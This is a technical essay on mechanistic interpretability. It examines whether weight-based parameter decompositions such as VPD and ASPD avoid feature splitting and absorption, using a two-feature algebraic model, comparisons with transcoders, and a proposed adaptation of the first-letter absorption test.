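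SPD sometimes split components spuriously when the penalty on importance values was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this splitting to an implementation detail that allowed masks to go below zero.

Splitting in VPD was measured by training decompositions with half, one, two and four times the usual number of available components. Each decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 components, counting those active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input, used nearly all of their latents at widths of both 4k and 32k.

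A second check compared directions between decompositions of different sizes, counting two components or latents as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger one. Only 2.7% of components in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. However, even between VPD runs that differed only in their random seed, the average similarity between an output direction and its closest counterpart was 0.48. Many components probably had no match at all, so the low rate of multiple matches is weak evidence about splitting, and the flat component counts are better evidence.

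Neither measurement can detect absorption, which changes what existing components read and write without adding new ones.

### Weights can absorb and still add up

The two-feature model, in which $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), carries over to a weight matrix. This calculation is an extension of that model and not a published result. Let $W$ be a linear map, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be orthogonal unit directions for the parent and child features. Consider two components:

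$$P_1 = Wf_1\,(f_1-\delta f_2)^\top, \qquad P_2 = (Wf_2+\delta Wf_1)\,f_2^\top.$$

The terms containing $\delta$ cancel when we add them:

$$P_1+P_2 = Wf_1f_1^\top + Wf_2f_2^\top.$$

This sum acts exactly like $W$ on any combination of the two features, for every value of $\delta$, so requiring components to sum to the weights doesn't rule out absorption.

Now consider an example of the child, where the input is $f_1+f_2$. The components output

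$$P_1(f_1+f_2) = (1-\delta)Wf_1, \qquad P_2(f_1+f_2) = Wf_2+\delta Wf_1.$$

At $\delta=1$, the parent's component outputs zero, so removing or scaling it changes nothing, and no adversarial mask can reveal a problem. The child's component likewise outputs zero when only the parent is present. The table uses the earlier frequencies, with the child present in 5% of activations and the parent appearing without the child in 20%.

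| Input | Frequency | Needed at $\delta=0$ | Needed at $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.20 | $P_1$ | $P_1$ |
| $f_1+f_2$ | 0.05 | $P_1$ and $P_2$ | $P_2$ |
| Average number needed | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Full absorption passes the tests that components sum to the weights and that unneeded components can be removed. It also requires fewer components on average, so a method that minimizes the number of needed components may favor it.

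The same example shows why the argument against splitting is sound but doesn't extend to absorption. A third component that was unneeded on both inputs would have to read nothing from $f_1$ and nothing from $f_1+f_2$, so it would read nothing from any combination of the two features. The removal requirement therefore limits the number of useful components to two. It doesn't determine whether those two correspond to the features or to the inputs, and in absorption they correspond to the inputs.

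Weight components also differ from latents when the child appears alone. At $\delta=1$, the input $f_2$ makes $P_2$ output $Wf_2+Wf_1$, and $P_1$ outputs $-Wf_1$ to remove the excess. The result is exact, but it takes two components instead of one. An SAE latent can't fire negatively, so the same example would cause a reconstruction error. If $p_{11}$ is the frequency of the two features together and $p_{01}$ is the frequency of the child alone, full absorption changes the average number of needed components by $p_{01}-p_{11}$. The average falls whenever the child appears with its parent more often than without it, so weight components could in principle absorb between features that are merely correlated.

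Absorption is probably also harder in weights. Suppose the child has strength 1 and the parent's strength $m$ varies. The parent's component then contributes $(m-\delta)Wf_1$, which is zero only when $m=\delta$. For strengths of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.75, setting $\delta=0.9$ leaves contributions of 0.1, 0 and −0.15 times $Wf_1$. The component is unneeded only if contributions of that size barely change the model's output. An SAE encoder is less constrained, because its cut-off sets the parent's latent to zero whenever $m$ is below $\delta$.

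Exact cancellation is also harder when there are many children. The activations in VPD's model have 768 coordinates, so a read direction can be orthogonal to at most 767 linearly independent activations. A component for S could stop reading the letter on some frequent words, but not independently for thousands. An SAE's encoder only has to stay below its threshold, which is easier for many words at once.

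This calculation covers one matrix and two clean features. Real features overlap, and nonlinear layers sit between the matrices. Training might also fail to find the arrangement with the lowest loss. Still, the calculation shows that the argument about splitting is not enough to establish that parameter decomposition prevents absorption.

### Could simplicity or grouping prevent it?

Limiting components to rank one makes no difference here, since both $P_1$ and $P_2$ have rank one at every $\delta$. A penalty on the size of singular values can make a difference. If $W$ preserves lengths and right angles for these two features, each component's only nonzero singular value is $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which rises from 1 without absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. The summed singular values of the needed components then average 0.30 without absorption and $0.25\times1.41=0.354$ with full absorption.

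So a penalty like APD's could discourage absorption in this example. Full absorption would have the lower penalty only if the child were present on more than 41% of the parent's occurrences, and no single word accounts for that large a share of the words starting with S. But if we raise singular values to a power below about 0.53 before adding them, full absorption again has the lower penalty, because the penalty is then closer to a count of components.

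VPD has no penalty on component size, and its simplicity term points the other way. If we treat every importance value as 0 or 1, the term is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in a batch and $s_c$ is the number of them on which component $c$ is needed. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because some components were doing two unrelated jobs, and the term makes one common component cost more than two rarer ones. Absorption makes the parent's component rarer. With their batches of 32,768 tokens and their relative weight of 0.5 on this term, the total sparsity cost in the example falls from 2.19 to 1.78. That is a reduction of 19%, compared with 17% from the count of needed components alone.

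Rank-one pieces are also only part of a component in the full theory. A mechanism may span several matrices or directions, so Bushnaq and colleagues offer a way to group the pieces after training. Their cost for a set of $k$ groups is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\left(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\right).$$

Here $s_i$ is how often group $i$ is needed, $r_i$ is its total rank, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty on rank. The first term measures the information needed to identify the groups in use, so merging pieces that the model often needs together reduces it.

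In the two-feature example with about 10,000 groups, this rule would tend to merge the parent's and child's components when there is no absorption and keep them separate when absorption is full. Without absorption, both components are needed on 5% of tokens, and the rule favors merging them if $\alpha$ is below about 3.3. With full absorption, they are never needed together, so merging has almost no benefit and increases the rank, which the rule penalizes.

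If something else did put an absorbed pair into one group, the absorption would disappear, because $P_1+P_2$ doesn't depend on $\delta$. The combined component would be needed on every word that starts with S, including "short". But it would no longer separate "short" from the first letter, and a group that covered S and hundreds of individual words would have a rank in the hundreds. Bushnaq and colleagues used grouping in few of their analyses, but they suggest that later methods could form the groups during training, which would relax the removal requirement inside each group.

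### The comparison with transcoders

For VPD's best-known quantitative result, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) with sparse versions and measured how much the model's cross-entropy rose. They compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to several later layers. At a given sparsity, VPD raised cross-entropy least, whether they measured sparsity by components per matrix, components per layer or active parameters.

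VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders it outperformed trained on squared error at each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues retrained the transcoders on KL divergence, VPD no longer had the best results throughout. The outcome depended on whether each layer received the original activations or activations containing errors from earlier replaced layers. The table shows the increase in cross-entropy.

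| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoder trained with earlier errors included | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders learned to compensate for the particular errors present in training, and failed when those errors were absent. VPD's stability is an advantage and supports the view that VPD's components are parts of the original computation. It also fits the earlier finding that dictionaries trained on KL alone can produce the right prediction through a different computation from the original model's.

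Such a comparison provides little evidence about absorption, because absorption doesn't change the output in the two-feature example. Absorption also reduces the number of components needed, so it could even account for some of a method's advantage.

The interpretability results don't measure absorption either. In the intruder test, a language model is given several examples on which a component is active and one on which it isn't, and has to identify the inactive one. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained on squared error once Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importance values below 0.1. Like other checks based on active examples, this test can't reveal cases where a component should be active but isn't.

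### Treating a transcoder as a set of weight components

Absorption scores do exist for transcoders, which *Weights Read and Write Features* explicitly connects to parameter decomposition. The paper describes each weight component by a read direction $v_c$, a write direction $u_c$ and a gate $g_c$ that determines when the component is active. Ignoring bias terms and any further sparsity rule, a transcoder fits this description with its encoder direction as $v_c$, its decoder direction as $u_c$, and a gate that is open whenever $v_c\cdot x$ is positive. In the two-feature example, the absorbed parent's read direction is $f_1-f_2$, so its dot product with $f_1+f_2$ is zero and it doesn't fire. The first-letter test checks for this kind of miss.

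*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) ran the *SAEBench* evaluations on transcoders, including the one for absorption. This is the nearest measured case, but the result doesn't tell us how VPD would score, because a transcoder's components don't have to sum to the model's weights and its training never switches inactive latents back on to check that they are harmless. An ordinary transcoder also replaces a whole MLP layer (two matrices and a nonlinearity), so its latents don't decompose any single matrix.

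Transcoders are also hard to compare with SAEs because they reconstruct an MLP's output, which is added to the activation passing through the model. That activation may already contain the first letter. If the MLP doesn't write the letter again, its transcoder has no letter direction to divide among latents. A difference between a transcoder and an SAE could then reflect what they reconstruct rather than how prone they are to absorption.

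*Weights Read and Write Features* also introduces activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which is less independent of SAEs than VPD is. In ASPD, a sparse encoder gates the weight components, and a separate decoder reconstructs the model's activations from the same encoder's output. That encoder and decoder form an SAE, trained on squared error with a Matryoshka loss. If the SAE's latent for S fails to fire on "short", the corresponding weight component is off there too, so ASPD inherits any absorption of this kind from the SAE.

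ASPD also leaves out the losses that require components to sum to the weights and to be removable in any combination. Adding random removal to its transcoder version lowered the intruder score from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, where guessing gives 0.20. The argument against splitting depends on the random-removal loss, so it doesn't cover ASPD. Tracing a known circuit in GPT-2 small turned up many components for a token that follows a name, only a few of which mattered, and the paper gives feature splitting as one possible reason.

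VPD itself did poorly in the paper's larger models. Its intruder scores were 0.20 on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, while ASPD scored 0.62 and 0.57. These runs may not show VPD at its best, because the paper used the same weight on the importance penalty for all three of its models, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this weight usually needs tuning for each new model. However, a version that adjusted the penalty automatically did no better. An absorption score would mean very little if no component recognisably tracks a letter.

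### What a first-letter test for weights would need

The standard test assumes that a latent has one firing strength and that it writes to the space where the probe is trained. Either assumption can fail for weight components, so applying the test to them first requires choosing where to train the probe, how to measure what a component writes, and when to count the component as active.

The probe is simplest to apply to the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers, which add their outputs to the main activation. Other matrices produce queries, keys or inputs to neurons, and would need probes in their own output spaces. In either case, researchers should train the probe on the matrix's own output, because a probe on the full activation could succeed by using information about the letter that an earlier layer added. If the probe fails on the matrix's output, the matrix probably doesn't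 add information about the letter, and researchers should leave it out of the score.

For the write direction, let $x$ be the input to the matrix, $y=Wx$ its output and $p$ the probe direction. The share of the letter that component $c$ supplies is

$$\frac{(v_c\cdot x)(u_c\cdot p)}{y\cdot p}.$$

The two factors in the numerator have to stay together because reversing the signs of both $u_c$ and $v_c$ leaves the component unchanged, so neither sign is meaningful alone. A component can also have different effects depending on whether it reads a positive or a negative amount. Bushnaq and colleagues observed this in some decompositions, so a search for main components should treat the two signs as separate candidates. The remainder that makes VPD's components sum to $W$ needs its own share, since it could carry some of the information about the letter.

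The hardest choice is when to count a component as firing. VPD provides an importance value, which predicts whether the model needs the component, and an activation, which measures how strongly the component responds to the input. A component can have a large activation and still be unneeded if later layers cancel its effect or don't use it. For importance, a threshold of 0.1 seems reasonable. Keeping only components above it gave a cross-entropy of 2.95, versus 2.94 for keeping all components above zero, so components with importance between 0 and 0.1 contribute little.

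Using both measures would distinguish cases that can look the same in an SAE's absorption score. The table lists the possible outcomes on "short", assuming the main component for S usually has high importance.

| Importance on "short" | Activation on "short" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | the component catches the letter |
| Near zero | Near zero | possible absorption, if the "short" component writes the letter |
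| Near zero | High | the output doesn't depend on the letter here, or training failed to enforce safe removal |
| High | Near zero | the importance function is probably wrong |

The second row is the arrangement in the calculation, where the parent's read direction cancels the child. A researcher could confirm it by checking that the "short" component supplies a large share of the letter, then removing the letter's direction from what that component writes and measuring the effect on spelling. The third row has no close equivalent in an SAE, where a latent that doesn't fire gives no further information. VPD trains on the model's output, so this third case could be common for first letters if they rarely affect the next word.

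VPD's importance function complicates the second row. It is an eight-layer transformer that takes the inputs to all 24 matrices across the whole text, including later tokens, so it can detect "short" without using anything the S-component reads. Scoring activation as well as importance guards against mistaking what the importance function detects for a property of the weights.

The choice of model also matters, because VPD's four-layer model may be unable to answer spelling prompts, which would leave only the projection score usable. It is less than half the size of Pythia-160M, which already seems to represent spelling poorly. ASPD has decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, and Dalili and Mahdavi have published absorption scores for SAEs on that model. The standard test could be used unchanged on the SAE inside ASPD, but ASPD's weight components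 would need the adapted test.
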